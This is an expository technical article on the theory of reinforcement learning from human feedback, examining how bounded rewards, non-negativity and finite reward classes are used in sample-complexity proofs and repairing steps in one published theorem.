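# Bounded Rewards and Finite Reward Classes in the Theory of RLHF

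## How reward models are trained and what the theorems assume

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. People compare answers to the same prompt, and a second model, the reward model, learns from those comparisons to score answers. A reinforcement-learning algorithm then adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher. OpenAI trained InstructGPT this way in 2022 and used the same method for ChatGPT.

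Researchers have developed a body of theory, much of it since 2023, about how many comparisons RLHF needs before the trained model comes close to the best one available. The answers depend on assumptions about the scores. Three common ones are that scores are never negative, that they never exceed a constant R_max, and that the learner picks its scoring function from a finite list. Neural networks do not fit these assumptions well, because their output can be any real number and their weights vary continuously. How much this mismatch matters depends on how the proofs use each assumption, and understanding that requires some knowledge of the training procedure.

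### From comparisons to scores

A prompt x comes from a distribution ρ, and the language model, or policy, π gives response y with probability π(y|x). The reference policy π_ref is the policy before RLHF, typically a model already tuned on example answers. To gather data, one samples two responses to the same prompt from π_ref and asks a labeller which is better. Repeating this n times gives n triples (x_i, y_i^w, y_i^l) of prompt, preferred response and rejected response.

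Labellers are inconsistent, so the theory treats their choices as random. Its usual description of that randomness is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(y preferred to y' given x) = σ(r(x,y) − r(x,y')), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Here r(x,y) is the reward, the score of response y to prompt x. The probability that one response is preferred to another depends only on the difference between their rewards. If the difference is 0, each response has a 50% chance of being preferred. A difference of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance, and a difference of 3 gives it about 95%. Adding 5 to every reward changes none of these probabilities. Wang, Liu and Jin (2023) point out in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* that preferences can therefore reveal a reward function only up to an additive constant.

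Maximum-likelihood fitting chooses the reward model's parameters θ so that the labellers' actual choices become as probable as possible. It maximises

(1/n) Σ_i log σ(r_θ(x_i, y_i^w) − r_θ(x_i, y_i^l)).

This is logistic regression with a reward difference in place of the linear predictor. If the model scores the preferred response higher by a margin d, the pair contributes log(1 + e^(−d)) to the loss. This contribution is 0.69 when d is 0, 0.13 when d is 2, and 2.13 when d is −2, where the model scores the rejected response higher by 2.

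In practice, labellers often rank several responses at once. According to *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023), InstructGPT's developers split each ranking of K responses into K(K−1)/2 pairs and fitted the pairs as above. The alternative is to fit the whole ranking with the Plackett–Luce model, in which the labeller picks a favourite with probability proportional to e^r, then a favourite among the rest, and so on. Zhu and colleagues prove that both methods converge to the true parameters and that the whole-ranking method has smaller variance in large samples.

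The proof by Zhu and colleagues covers linear rewards, r_θ(x,y) = ⟨θ, φ(x,y)⟩, where φ(x,y) is a fixed list of d numerical features. For a language model, φ would usually be the network without its last layer. InstructGPT's training could also change φ, but Zhu and colleagues say they freeze it and fit only the last layer to keep the analysis simple.

### From scores to a policy

Once there is a reward model, the second stage looks for the policy that maximises, for each prompt,

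E[r(x,y)] − β·KL(π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x)),

with the expectation over responses y drawn from π. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence in the second term is the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) under π. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as π moves away. The weight β sets the price of moving. (Many papers write 1/η or 1/γ for it.) The reason for charging a price is that the reward model has seen only responses that π_ref tends to produce, and its scores for anything else are extrapolation.

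This problem has an exact solution:

π_r(y|x) = π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is whatever makes the probabilities sum to one. To see why, solve the formula for r and substitute the result into the objective. The objective becomes β log Z(x) − β·KL(π ‖ π_r). The first term does not depend on π, and the second is at its best, zero, only when π equals π_r.

If a prompt has two possible responses, with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 under π_ref and rewards 0 and 2, then with β = 1 the optimal policy raises the probability of the second response from 0.1 to 0.45. With β = 0.5 it rises to 0.86, and with β = 2 only to 0.23. Raising both rewards by the same amount would change nothing, because the increase cancels when we normalize by Z(x). Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF*, find that for a broad family of divergences, not only KL, two rewards that differ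 only by a function of the prompt have the same optimal policy.

Nobody computes Z(x) for a real language model, since it is a sum over every possible response. Developers commonly use proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook-style account of deep learning theory, describes as one approximate optimiser for the objective. Many theorems omit this approximation and put the fitted reward directly into the formula. Li, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, object that this leaves out the reinforcement learning itself. They analyse gradient ascent on the policy instead, but they assume the learner observes the true rewards, and they use no preference data.

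### Two value gaps

Let r⋆ be the true reward and r̂ the fitted one, and let π⋆ and π̂ be the policies that the formula gives for each. Let J(π) be the expected true reward under π. One natural measure of failure is the unregularised value gap, J(π⋆) − J(π̂), which is the true reward lost by using π̂ instead of π⋆. The regularised value gap subtracts each policy's KL penalty from its expected true reward before taking the difference. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (Aminian, Asadi and colleagues, 2025) bounds both, under the similar names "optimality gap" and "sub-optimality gap".

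The regularised gap and the gap in true reward can rank policies differently. Since π⋆ maximises the penalised objective, the regularised gap is never negative, and by the substitution above it equals β·KL(π̂ ‖ π⋆). But π⋆ does not maximise reward alone. Suppose that in the two-response example with β = 1, the reward model scores the second response 3 when its true reward is 2. Then π̂ gives that response with probability 0.69 and earns about 0.48 more true reward than π⋆, but it has a regularised gap of 0.12 because its KL penalty exceeds that of π⋆ by more than the extra reward.

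Papers also differ in which policy they compare the learned policy with. Zhu and colleagues use the policy that always gives the response with the highest true reward. *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Uehara and colleagues, 2023) allows any target policy that the data represent well enough. Convergence rates can therefore refer to different quantities. Aminian and colleagues, for example, obtain 1/n for the regularised gap and 1/√n for the unregularised one.

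### Realizability and coverage

Realizability is the assumption that the true reward function belongs to the reward class R, the set from which the learner chooses. Without it, even the best function in R may be wrong, no matter how much data the learner has. Zhan and colleagues and Wu and colleagues state realizability as a formal assumption. Aminian and colleagues write the true reward as r_θ⋆, which places it in the same parametrised family as the fitted reward.

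The theorems make assumptions about the data's coverage because a reward model may be accurate on the responses that labellers compared and badly wrong on those that the new policy produces. Zhu and colleagues construct a problem with four possible responses in which the policy that maximises the maximum-likelihood reward estimate has an expected loss of at least 0.1, however large the number of comparisons, n. On the same problem, a pessimistic learner, which scores each policy by the least favourable reward function consistent with the data, has a loss that shrinks like 1/√n.

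Global coverage, the strictest coverage condition, requires a single constant C such that the ratio π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) is at most C for every policy π, prompt x and response y. For any response y, some policy always gives y, so π_ref(y|x) must be at least 1/C. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ strings of ten tokens. At least one of them must have a probability of about 10⁻⁴⁷ or less under π_ref, so C must be at least about 10⁴⁷.

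Aminian and colleagues' main theorems use a local version, which applies only to policies within a chosen KL divergence of π_ref. It is weaker, though perhaps by less than one would hope. A policy can move 9% of its probability onto that rarest string and keep its KL divergence under 10, so with a KL limit of 10 the constant is still around 10⁴⁶.

Because rewards are bounded, the policies that the formula produces have a much smaller maximum probability ratio to π_ref than the worst policy in the KL ball. If every reward lies between 0 and R_max, then Z(x) is at least 1, so π_r(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) cannot exceed e^(R_max/β). With R_max = 1 and β = 0.1, this limit is about 22,000, which is large but workable. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) derives a two-sided limit of this kind from a uniform bound on rewards.

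Zhan and colleagues require the data to cover only the target policy. Their coefficient compares how large a candidate reward's error can be on the target's advantage over a reference distribution with its error on the pairs in the data. Other papers study online learning, in which the learner collects new comparisons as it goes. These papers usually replace coverage with the eluder dimension, which measures how often a function in a class can fit all earlier inputs and still have a large error on a new one. Wang, Hong and Wang (2026), in *When Greedy Sampling Explores*, use the KL penalty to remove the eluder dimension from their bounds. For rewards between 0 and 1 that the learner observes directly, this introduces a factor of e^(2/β), which comes from the limit on the ratio between policies of the form π_r. Their result is strongest when the penalty is large; as β falls, algorithms that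 explore deliberately have the better guarantee.

### The three assumptions, and who makes them

Aminian and colleagues put their conditions on the reward into two numbered assumptions. Under Assumption 4.1 the true and the learned reward are "non-negative functions and bounded by R_max". Under Assumption 4.2 the reward class is finite. Separated out, that makes three conditions:

- **Non-negativity:** r⋆(x,y) ≥ 0 and r̂(x,y) ≥ 0 for every prompt and response.
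- **Upper bound:** r⋆(x,y) ≤ R_max and r̂(x,y) ≤ R_max for every prompt and response.
- **Finite class:** |R| < ∞, where |R| is the number of functions in R.

The first two conditions apply to the learned reward as well as the true one. Nobody knows before training which candidate the data will select, so every candidate has to satisfy them. Zhan and colleagues accordingly require 0 ≤ r ≤ r_max for all r in the class. The limits must also hold for every response, including gibberish that no labeller would see, so a reward that stays within range only on average or on the training data does not qualify. The third condition sets no maximum number of candidates. The class can be very large because the bound that Aminian and colleagues prove for the regularised gap depends on its size only through log|R|, whereas the range enters through a factor of e^(4R_max).

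Other papers make different choices, partly because their settings differ. Aminian and colleagues treat a whole response as one action. *Dataset Reset Policy Optimization for RLHF* (Chang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) treats it as a trajectory of up to H steps, in which each state is a partial sentence. The reward bound may then apply to each step, to the total, or to both. Several papers also replace σ with a general link function, which is any increasing function that turns reward differences into probabilities.

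| Work | Range of rewards | Reward class | Preference model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues (2023) | −LB to LB, from features of norm at most L and parameters of norm at most B | Linear, bounded norm | Bradley–Terry; Plackett–Luce for rankings |
| Zhan and colleagues (2023) | 0 to r_max per trajectory | General; bound depends on the bracketing number | General link, Bradley–Terry as the main example |
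| Wang and colleagues (2023) | 0 to 1 per step, or 0 to H per trajectory | General; bound depends on the eluder dimension | Known link with slope bounded away from zero; also general preferences |
| Chang and colleagues (2024) | 0 to 1 per step, total at most r_max | General function class | General link, Bradley–Terry as the main example |
| Aminian and colleagues (2025) | 0 to R_max | Finite | Bradley–Terry |
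| Li and colleagues (2026) | −CD to CD, from features of norm at most C and a true parameter of norm at most D | Linear | None: the learner observes true rewards |
| Wu and colleagues (2026) | 0 to 1 | Finite | Bradley–Terry |
| Wang and colleagues (2026) | 0 to 1 | Finite | Bradley–Terry; also general preferences and observed rewards |

All eight papers assume that the true reward is bounded, but the two linear papers do not assume it is non-negative, because the inner product of two bounded vectors can take either sign. At least where the Bradley–Terry model holds, an upper limit of 1 in one row and R_max in another are different assumptions and not a change of units, because σ as written has a fixed scale. Zhu and colleagues mention that all rewards could be divided by a temperature parameter, but they set that parameter to 1.

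The 2023 papers already handled infinite classes, and the finite class appears only in the later rows, so in this sample it is not an early assumption that later work relaxed. Wang and colleagues (2026) say that they adopt it "for simplicity" and that similar arguments extend to infinite classes under suitable conditions on covering numbers, which count how many functions it takes to come within a chosen distance of every member of a class. The bracketing number in Zhan and colleagues' row is closely related. It counts the pairs of functions, one lower and one upper, needed to enclose every preference model in the class between two close limits. For a finite class it is at most the number of functions, and for linear functions of d features its logarithm is about d, up to logarithmic factors, as *Thompson Sampling in Online RLHF with General Function Approximation* (2025) records.

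Aminian and colleagues name the bounded reward as the main limitation of their work. They suggest extending the analysis to unbounded rewards that are sub-Gaussian, meaning that their tails shrink at least as fast as those of some normal distribution. *Post-Training at the Edge of Detectability* (2026) assumes sub-Gaussian rewards instead of bounded ones. Aminian and colleagues do not raise a similar concern about the finite class in their conclusion.

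## Where a standard proof uses each assumption

The main theorem of *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* lists all three assumptions, and its proof is short enough to follow in full. The proof follows the same steps as most in this literature. Maximum likelihood gives accurate preference probabilities, which give accurate reward differences, which in turn give a policy close to the best one. Some lines of the published proof need repair, and the repairs clarify what each assumption does.

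Aminian and colleagues study training against several reference models at once. They merge these into one policy, a weighted geometric mean rescaled so that its probabilities sum to one, and draw the comparison data from it. With a single reference model, the merged policy is π_ref and the proof is the same.

### From a finite class to preference probabilities

A data point consists of a prompt with two responses, z = (x, y, y'), and a label o that records which response the labeller preferred. Through the Bradley–Terry model, each candidate reward function r assigns a probability P_r(o|z) to each label. The proof compares two such distributions by their squared Hellinger distance,

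H²(P, Q) = Σ_o (√P(o) − √Q(o))².

If one model gives y a 50% chance of being preferred and another gives it 60%, H² is about 0.01. Let H²(r) be the average of this distance between P_r and P_r⋆ when prompts come from ρ and both responses come from π_ref. The aim is to show that H²(r̂) is small.

Take one candidate r, fixed before any data arrive. For each data point, form the square root of the likelihood ratio, √(P_r(o_i|z_i)/P_r⋆(o_i|z_i)). The labels follow P_r⋆, so the expected value of this quantity is

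E_z Σ_o P_r⋆(o|z)·√(P_r(o|z)/P_r⋆(o|z)) = E_z Σ_o √(P_r(o|z)·P_r⋆(o|z)) = 1 − H²(r)/2.

This is at most exp(−H²(r)/2). The data points are independent, so the product of all n square roots has an expected value of at most exp(−n·H²(r)/2). Markov's inequality limits the chance that a non-negative quantity exceeds its mean by a large factor. Applied to the product with the factor |R|/δ, it gives

Π_i √(P_r(o_i|z_i)/P_r⋆(o_i|z_i)) ≤ (|R|/δ)·exp(−n·H²(r)/2),

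except with probability at most δ/|R|. The product is the exponential of half the log-likelihood ratio, hence the name "exponential-moment argument".

So far r was fixed in advance, but r̂ depends on the data. The learner picks whichever candidate happens to fit best, and a guarantee for each candidate separately does not cover a choice made after seeing the labels. The union bound closes this hole. The probability that the inequality fails for at least one candidate is at most the sum of the individual failure probabilities, which is |R| times δ/|R|, or δ. With probability at least 1 − δ the inequality therefore holds for all candidates at once, including r̂. Since r⋆ is itself in the class and r̂ maximises the likelihood, the product for r̂ is at least 1. Putting 1 on the left and taking logarithms gives

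H²(r̂) ≤ 2·log(|R|/δ)/n.

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) use the bound with exactly this constant in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*. For a class of a million functions, δ = 0.05 and 10,000 comparisons, the bound is about 0.0034, which corresponds to a typical error of at most 0.06 in a preference probability. For a class of a trillion functions, the bound would rise only to 0.0061.

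Only this step needs the class to be finite. If |R| is infinite, so is the bound, but Chang and colleagues note that covering numbers can replace |R|. The step also needs realizability, because if r⋆ is not in the class, the product for r̂ may be less than 1.

The likelihood-ratio argument does not require bounded rewards. A candidate with very large rewards may assign a label a probability of e^(−50), so its log-likelihood on one data point can be as low as −50. But the square root of the likelihood ratio has a mean of at most 1 whatever the rewards are, and the argument uses no other bound on the ratio. A more familiar proof would apply Hoeffding's inequality to the average logistic loss, but this requires a bounded loss, and therefore bounded reward differences, and gives an error of order 1/√n instead of 1/n.

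The proof uses the square root of the likelihood ratio because the plain ratio has a mean of exactly 1 for every candidate r that gives both labels positive probability. Applying Markov's inequality to the plain ratio would therefore give the same bound however far r is from r⋆. The mean of the square root is below 1 by half the squared Hellinger distance.

### From probabilities to reward differences

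For a pair of responses, let Δ⋆ = r⋆(x,y) − r⋆(x,y') and Δ̂ = r̂(x,y) − r̂(x,y'). The Hellinger bound controls σ(Δ̂) − σ(Δ⋆), because the squared difference between two preference probabilities is never more than H². What the policy depends on, however, is the rewards. By the mean value theorem,

σ(Δ̂) − σ(Δ⋆) = σ'(ξ)·(Δ̂ − Δ⋆)

for some ξ between Δ⋆ and Δ̂. Dividing by the slope turns an error in probability into an error in reward, so the proof needs a slope that cannot be too close to zero.

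Differentiating σ gives

σ'(z) = e^(−z)/(1 + e^(−z))² = 1/(2 + e^z + e^(−z)).

The slope is greatest at z = 0 and falls off symmetrically on either side. If all rewards lie between 0 and R_max, then Δ⋆ and Δ̂ both lie between −R_max and R_max, and so does ξ. The smallest slope on that interval is at its ends. One divided by that slope is the slope constant,

κ = 2 + e^(R_max) + e^(−R_max).

Hence |Δ̂ − Δ⋆| ≤ κ·|σ(Δ̂) − σ(Δ⋆)|. Squaring, averaging over pairs from π_ref and inserting the Hellinger bound gives

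E[(Δ̂ − Δ⋆)²] ≤ 2κ²·log(|R|/δ)/n.

The proof uses the bound on rewards mainly here. Without it, κ would be infinite, because the slope of σ gets arbitrarily close to zero over the whole real line. Non-negativity matters only because, together with the upper bound, it fixes the width of the reward range.

The point ξ can lie anywhere between the true and fitted reward differences, so the proof needs a bound on the fitted reward as well as the true one. Suppose the true difference is 3, which gives a preference probability of 0.953. A fitted difference of 10 gives 0.99995, so the probability error is less than 0.05 while the reward error is 7. With a fitted difference of 20, the reward error would grow to 17 but the probability error would hardly change, so the comparisons provide almost no evidence of such errors.

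Papers impose the limit on the learned reward in different ways. Aminian and colleagues and Chang and colleagues include it in the definition of the reward class. Wang and colleagues (2023) study an algorithm that requests comparisons as it runs. The algorithm converts an observed preference frequency into a reward difference by searching only between −H and H, where H is the largest possible total reward. The number of comparisons it needs grows in proportion to κ², as in the bound above.

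Wang and colleagues (2023) also prove that some condition on the slope of σ is unavoidable. If the labeller always prefers the response with the higher reward, σ is a step function with zero slope everywhere except at the step, and they show that the best policy can then be impossible to identify. For example, suppose three responses have rewards of either 1, 0.9 and 0 or 1, 0.1 and 0. A labeller who never errs gives identical answers in both cases, but the formula for π_r gives the middle response different probabilities because it depends on the sizes of the rewards. A noisy labeller reveals the size of a difference through how often the lower-reward response wins, but the learner must know how that frequency depends on the difference. They also prove that the best policy may be indeterminate even if σ is known to be one of just two functions.

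Aminian and colleagues do not derive κ. They import a ready-made lemma, which they attribute both to Chang and colleagues and to Huang and colleagues:

E[(Δ̂ − Δ⋆)²] ≤ 128·e^(4R_max)·R_max²·log(|R|/δ)/n.

Chang and colleagues state their result as an unspecified constant times κ²·log(|R|/δ)/n, with no separate factor of R_max². The explicit expression matches that of Huang and colleagues, who multiply the Hellinger bound of 2·log(|Π|/δ)/n by 64·e^(4R_max)·R_max², where Π is a class of policies.

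Huang and colleagues needed the larger factor for a different purpose, to control rewards that can exceed R_max. They modify direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. Each policy then defines an implicit reward through its probability ratio to π_ref. They clip differences in this reward to the interval from −2R_max to 2R_max, twice as wide as the true differences require. Over that interval the slope constant grows like e^(2R_max), and its square like e^(4R_max).

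In the setting of Aminian and colleagues, every candidate reward lies between 0 and R_max, so the narrower interval is enough. Since κ is at most 4·e^(R_max), the bound with κ is at most 32·e^(2R_max)·log(|R|/δ)/n. Their assumptions therefore support an exponent of 2R_max. Their theorem has 4R_max because it uses a lemma built for unbounded implicit rewards.

Huang and colleagues assume that R_max is at least 1, but Aminian and colleagues do not repeat this assumption. Without it the lemma can fail, because R_max² tends to zero as R_max does, while κ never falls below 4. Suppose that R_max is 0.01, π_ref gives two responses equal probability, and the class has two reward functions. The true one assigns 0 to both responses, and the other differs only in assigning 0.01 to one of them. From 10,000 comparisons, maximum likelihood picks the wrong function about 43% of the time, and the mean squared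 error is then 5 × 10⁻⁵. With δ = 0.25, the lemma implies that the error is below 3 × 10⁻⁶ at least 75% of the time. R_max is only an upper limit, so anyone with smaller rewards can fix this by setting it to 1.

### From differences to single rewards

The data identify differences in reward between responses to the same prompt, but the value of a policy depends on the reward of each response it gives. Let e(x,y) = r⋆(x,y) − r̂(x,y) be the error on a single response. So far, e could be large for every response to a prompt if it is the same for all of them, because adding the same constant to all their rewards doesn't change the comparisons.

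Aminian and colleagues start from an inequality for the regularised gap at a prompt x:

gap ≤ Σ_y e(x,y)·(π⋆(y|x) − π̂(y|x)).

The bound follows from the concavity of the penalised objective. A concave function lies below its tangent, so the gap is at most the slope of the objective at π̂ times the step from π̂ to π⋆. The slope is r⋆ − β·log(π̂/π_ref) plus a constant. By the solution formula, β·log(π̂/π_ref) equals r̂ minus a term that depends only on the prompt, so the slope is r⋆ − r̂ plus terms that don't affect the bound.

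Both policies sum to one. Subtracting any function h(x) of the prompt from the error therefore leaves the sum unchanged, because h(x) multiplies a total of zero. Aminian and colleagues choose h(x) to be the average error under π_ref. For two independent responses y and y' from π_ref, half the mean squared difference between their errors equals the variance of the error, so

E_ref[(e(x,y) − h(x))²] = ½·E[(Δ̂ − Δ⋆)²].

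The published proof uses Jensen's inequality here, which gives the same relation without the ½.

The step from pairs to single responses is thus sound in principle, but the printed derivation contains careless errors. One equation groups h(x) with the policies when it belongs with the rewards. Later, h(x) is missing from the squared error for two lines and reappears in the third. Carrying h(x) through correctly from the start fixes the problem.

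Chang et al. and Huang et al. both deal with the unknown constant by comparing each policy's expected error with that of π_ref, so that every term in the proof becomes a difference between two responses. None of these arguments needs the learned reward to have the right absolute level.

### From reward error to policy error

The inequality for the gap multiplies an error in reward by a change in policy. A small reward error should produce a small change in policy, so the product should be of the order of the squared reward error, which gives the 1/n rate.

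Aminian and colleagues apply the mean value theorem to the probability of each response. They treat π(y|x) as a function of the reward of y alone, with derivative (1/β)·π(y|x)·(1 − π(y|x)). That derivative is correct when only the reward of y changes. But replacing r⋆ with r̂ may also change the rewards of other responses, and the proof leaves out their effect on π(y|x) through the normalising sum Z(x).

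The omission makes the equation false in general. Suppose there are three responses, each with probability 1/3 under π_ref, with β = 1, true rewards of 1, 0 and 2, and fitted rewards of 0. The average error is 1, which is also the error on the response with true reward 1. The paper's equation therefore implies that π⋆ and π̂ give that response the same probability, but π⋆ gives it 0.24 and π̂ gives it 0.33.

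The conclusion survives, because one can follow all the rewards together. Let r_λ = r̂ + λ·(r⋆ − r̂), so that r_λ moves from the fitted reward to the true one as λ goes from 0 to 1, and let π_λ be the policy that the formula gives for r_λ. Differentiating the formula shows that the average of e under π_λ changes at the rate Var_λ(e)/β, where Var_λ(e) is the variance of the error under π_λ. Adding up these changes gives an exact identity:

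Σ_y e(x,y)·(π⋆(y|x) − π̂(y|x)) = (1/β)·∫₀¹ Var_λ(e) dλ.

A variance is at most the mean squared distance from any fixed value, so Var_λ(e) ≤ E_λ[(e − h)²]. This average is under π_λ, whereas the data control the average under π_ref. If π_λ(y|x) is never more than C times π_ref(y|x), changing from one to the other costs at most a factor of C. Combining the three steps, and averaging over prompts, gives

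regularised gap ≤ (C/β)·κ²·log(|R|/δ)/n.

A proof can also bound the gap without analyzing how the policy changes with the reward. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average absolute error under either policy is at most √C times the root mean squared error under π_ref. This gives a bound of order 1/√n with no factor of 1/β outside C. Huang et al. and Chang et al. use this kind of argument for the true reward, where the comparison policy need not have the form π_r. Huang et al. also replace the largest ratio of π to π_ref with its average under π, which can be much smaller when only a few rare responses have large ratios.

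The proof uses the reward bound again in the constant C, because π_r/π_ref is at most e^(R_max/β) when rewards lie between 0 and R_max. The ratio is also at least e^(−R_max/β), since Z(x) is at most e^(R_max/β). Only the width of the reward range matters, because a constant added to r cancels in π_r.

The limit applies to every policy the proof uses. Each r_λ is a weighted average of r̂ and r⋆, so it stays between 0 and R_max if both do. Here again, the learned reward must stay within the limit, as well as the true one.

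Aminian and colleagues do not use the ratio limit in this way. They assume that C covers every policy within some KL divergence of π_ref, but do not say how large that divergence must be. R_max/β is large enough, because the ratio limit keeps the KL divergence of every π_λ below that value. The limit also makes the assumption unnecessary, because the proof evaluates coverage only for policies of the form π_λ, and C = e^(R_max/β) is enough for those. The far larger constant for the worst policy in the KL ball is not needed.

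Chang and colleagues need a similar argument for a policy improved in stages. They show that after t − 1 updates its KL divergence from the starting policy is at most r_max·(t − 1)/λ, where r_max bounds the total reward and λ is their penalty weight. They then assume a coverage constant for policies within that distance. A bound on the reward thus limits how far training can move the policy, in one step or many.

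The exponential bound cannot be improved in general. If a very rare response has reward R_max and all others have reward 0, Z(x) stays close to 1 and the ratio comes close to e^(R_max/β). Huang and colleagues regard this as a weakness of the KL penalty. They add a penalty based on the χ²-divergence, which averages the square of π/π_ref − 1 under π_ref, so it penalizes large ratios more heavily. The optimal policy's ratio is then at most of order 1 + R_max/β. This bound still requires a bounded reward, but it grows only linearly in 1/β.

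### The two theorems

Theorem 5.5 of Aminian and colleagues, with 1/β in place of their γ, states that with probability at least 1 − δ

regularised gap ≤ (1/β)·C·128·e^(4R_max)·R_max²·log(|R|/δ)/n.

Each factor comes from one step of the proof.

| Factor | Step that produces it | What the step assumes |
|---|---|---|
| 2·log(\|R\|/δ)/n | Maximum likelihood and the union bound | Finite class, realizability, independent comparisons |
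| 64·e^(4R_max)·R_max² | Conversion of probabilities into reward differences | Limits on the true and the learned reward; R_max at least 1 |
| C | Change from averages under π_ref to averages under π_λ | Coverage, or bounded rewards with C = e^(R_max/β) |
| 1/β | Response of the policy to a change in reward | The policy solves the penalised problem exactly |

The repaired argument replaces the theorem's factor of 128·e^(4R_max)·R_max² with κ², which is smaller by a factor of at least 8·e^(2R_max)·R_max². The argument also does not require R_max ≥ 1. The rate in n and the dependence on |R|, C and β are unchanged.

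The theorem as printed covers each prompt separately, but the proof does not support that, because the lemma of Huang and colleagues averages the squared error over prompts as well as responses. Chang and colleagues let every episode begin at the same state, so their setting has only one prompt and the distinction disappears. With many prompts, however large n is, some prompt may be so rare that the data almost certainly contain no comparison of its responses. If two candidates differ only on that prompt, the learner cannot distinguish them from the data and may choose the wrong one. Aminian and colleagues add in a footnote that their results also hold for the value averaged over prompts, and the proof does support that version.

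Their Theorem 5.6 concerns the unregularised gap, which counts only true reward. It states that for some constant c

unregularised gap ≤ (bound of Theorem 5.5) + c·8·R_max·e^(2R_max)·√(2C·log(|R|/δ)/n).

The proof writes the unregularised gap as the regularised gap plus β·(KL(π̂ ‖ π_ref) − KL(π⋆ ‖ π_ref)). The added term is proportional to the reward error, whereas the regularised gap is proportional to its square. Since 8√2 is the square root of 128, the expression that multiplies c is √C times the square root of the imported lemma's bound. The added term dominates for large n, so the rate drops from 1/n to 1/√n. The regularised gap keeps the 1/n rate because π⋆ maximises the penalised objective, and near a maximum a small change in policy has only a second-order effect. True reward alone is not maximised at π⋆, so the same change has a first-order effect on it.

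The constant c depends on R_max and β. In the appendix, the term carries a factor of 2R_max/β + 1, which the theorem statement absorbs into c. The √n term in the proof's bound therefore depends on β through C and also grows like 1/β as the penalty weakens.

The appendix derivation has other problems. It reuses the single-response derivative, and its application of Cauchy–Schwarz leaves a sum over all responses that is not weighted by their probabilities. The next line bounds this sum as though it were an average, but the sum can grow with the number of possible responses, which is enormous for a language model.

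The path from r̂ to r⋆ again supplies a repair. The average of r⋆ under π_λ changes at the rate Cov_λ(r⋆, e)/β, where Cov_λ is the covariance under π_λ. A covariance is at most the product of the two standard deviations, and a quantity between 0 and R_max has a standard deviation of at most R_max/2. Together with the earlier bound on the variance of e, this gives, on average over prompts,

unregularised gap ≤ (κ·R_max/(2β))·√(C·log(|R|/δ)/n).

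The 1/n term is no longer needed, and the dependence on β is explicit. The factor R_max/2 comes from using the reward bound in a way that the proof for the regularised gap does not. Here the bound applies only to the true reward, and it limits how much of that reward can be lost when probability shifts by a given amount.

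## Non-negative rewards

In most of the theory, non-negativity is only a choice of where to put zero. Take any function c(x) of the prompt and let r'(x,y) = r(x,y) + c(x). Then

r'(x,y) − r'(x,y') = r(x,y) − r(x,y'),

π_ref(y|x)·e^(r'(x,y)/β) / Σ_z π_ref(z|x)·e^(r'(x,z)/β) = π_r(y|x).

In the second line, e^(c(x)/β) cancels between the numerator and the sum, so the shift leaves both the Bradley–Terry probabilities and the optimal policy unchanged. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced DPO, calls reward functions that differ by such a shift equivalent and states both facts as lemmas. Aminian and colleagues prove that a constant shift leaves the optimal policy unchanged in an appendix to the paper in which they assume non-negativity.

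Subtracting a reward function's lowest value at each prompt makes it non-negative. Aminian and colleagues assume a finite set of possible responses, so this lowest value always exists, and requiring non-negativity alone excludes no real-valued reward function. Shifting every candidate in a finite class by its own minimum at each prompt does not enlarge the class, and the shifted true reward still belongs to it. Each candidate's likelihood and policy stay the same.

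Adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change the width of the range. Rewards between −3 and 2 become rewards between 0 and 5, so a theorem for non-negative rewards applies with R_max = 5, not 2. Some papers use the range from −R_max/2 to R_max/2, which has the same width but is centered at zero. Shifting the rewards for each prompt separately, however, can reduce R_max. Suppose the rewards for one prompt lie between 0 and 1 and those for another between 9 and 10. Then R_max is 10 and the slope constant κ is about 22,000. Subtracting 9 from the second prompt's rewards reduces R_max to 1 and κ to about 5.

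R_max can be lowered this way only if labellers always compare responses to the same prompt. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, argue for comparing responses to different prompts as well. A shift changes the reward difference in such a comparison by c(x₁) − c(x₂), so the data also determine how rewards differ between prompts. If the comparisons connect all the prompts, the shift must be the same for every prompt. A constant shift can still make bounded rewards non-negative, but in the example R_max has to stay at 10.

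### What non-negativity leaves undetermined

For two responses, the rewards (0, 1) and (1, 2) both lie in [0, 2], and both give the second response a 73% chance of being preferred. Any set of comparisons is equally likely under either, so the data cannot be used to distinguish them. In general, if the largest and smallest rewards for a prompt differ by w, the constants that can be added to all of that prompt's rewards while keeping them in [0, R_max] form an interval of length R_max − w.

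Some analyses assume that the squared error of the fitted reward, (r̂ − r⋆)², is small on average under π_ref. Comparisons alone cannot ensure this. If the true rewards of two responses are 0 and 1 and the estimates are 1 and 2, every predicted preference is right, but the squared error is 1 on both responses. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) calls the assumption "somewhat unnatural" for learners that see only comparisons, and questions whether a numerical reward then means anything more than an ordering of the responses. Under the Bradley–Terry model it does mean more, because preference frequencies also determine the sizes of the reward differences. The proof in the previous section needs only those differences.

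Fixing the reward of a baseline response at zero does remove the ambiguity. With the first response as baseline, the rewards (0, 1) and (1, 2) both become (0, 1). The algorithm of Wang and colleagues (2023) runs a random policy once and uses the resulting trajectory, τ_0, as its baseline. When it needs a reward for another trajectory τ, it computes r(τ) − r(τ_0) under each remaining candidate reward function. If the values are roughly the same, it uses that value. Otherwise, it collects repeated comparisons of τ with τ_0 and converts the observed preference frequency into a reward difference.

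Wang and colleagues assume that the true total reward lies between 0 and H, but their anchored rewards can be as low as −H because some trajectories may be worse than the baseline τ_0. Anchored rewards are all non-negative only if τ_0 is the worst trajectory.

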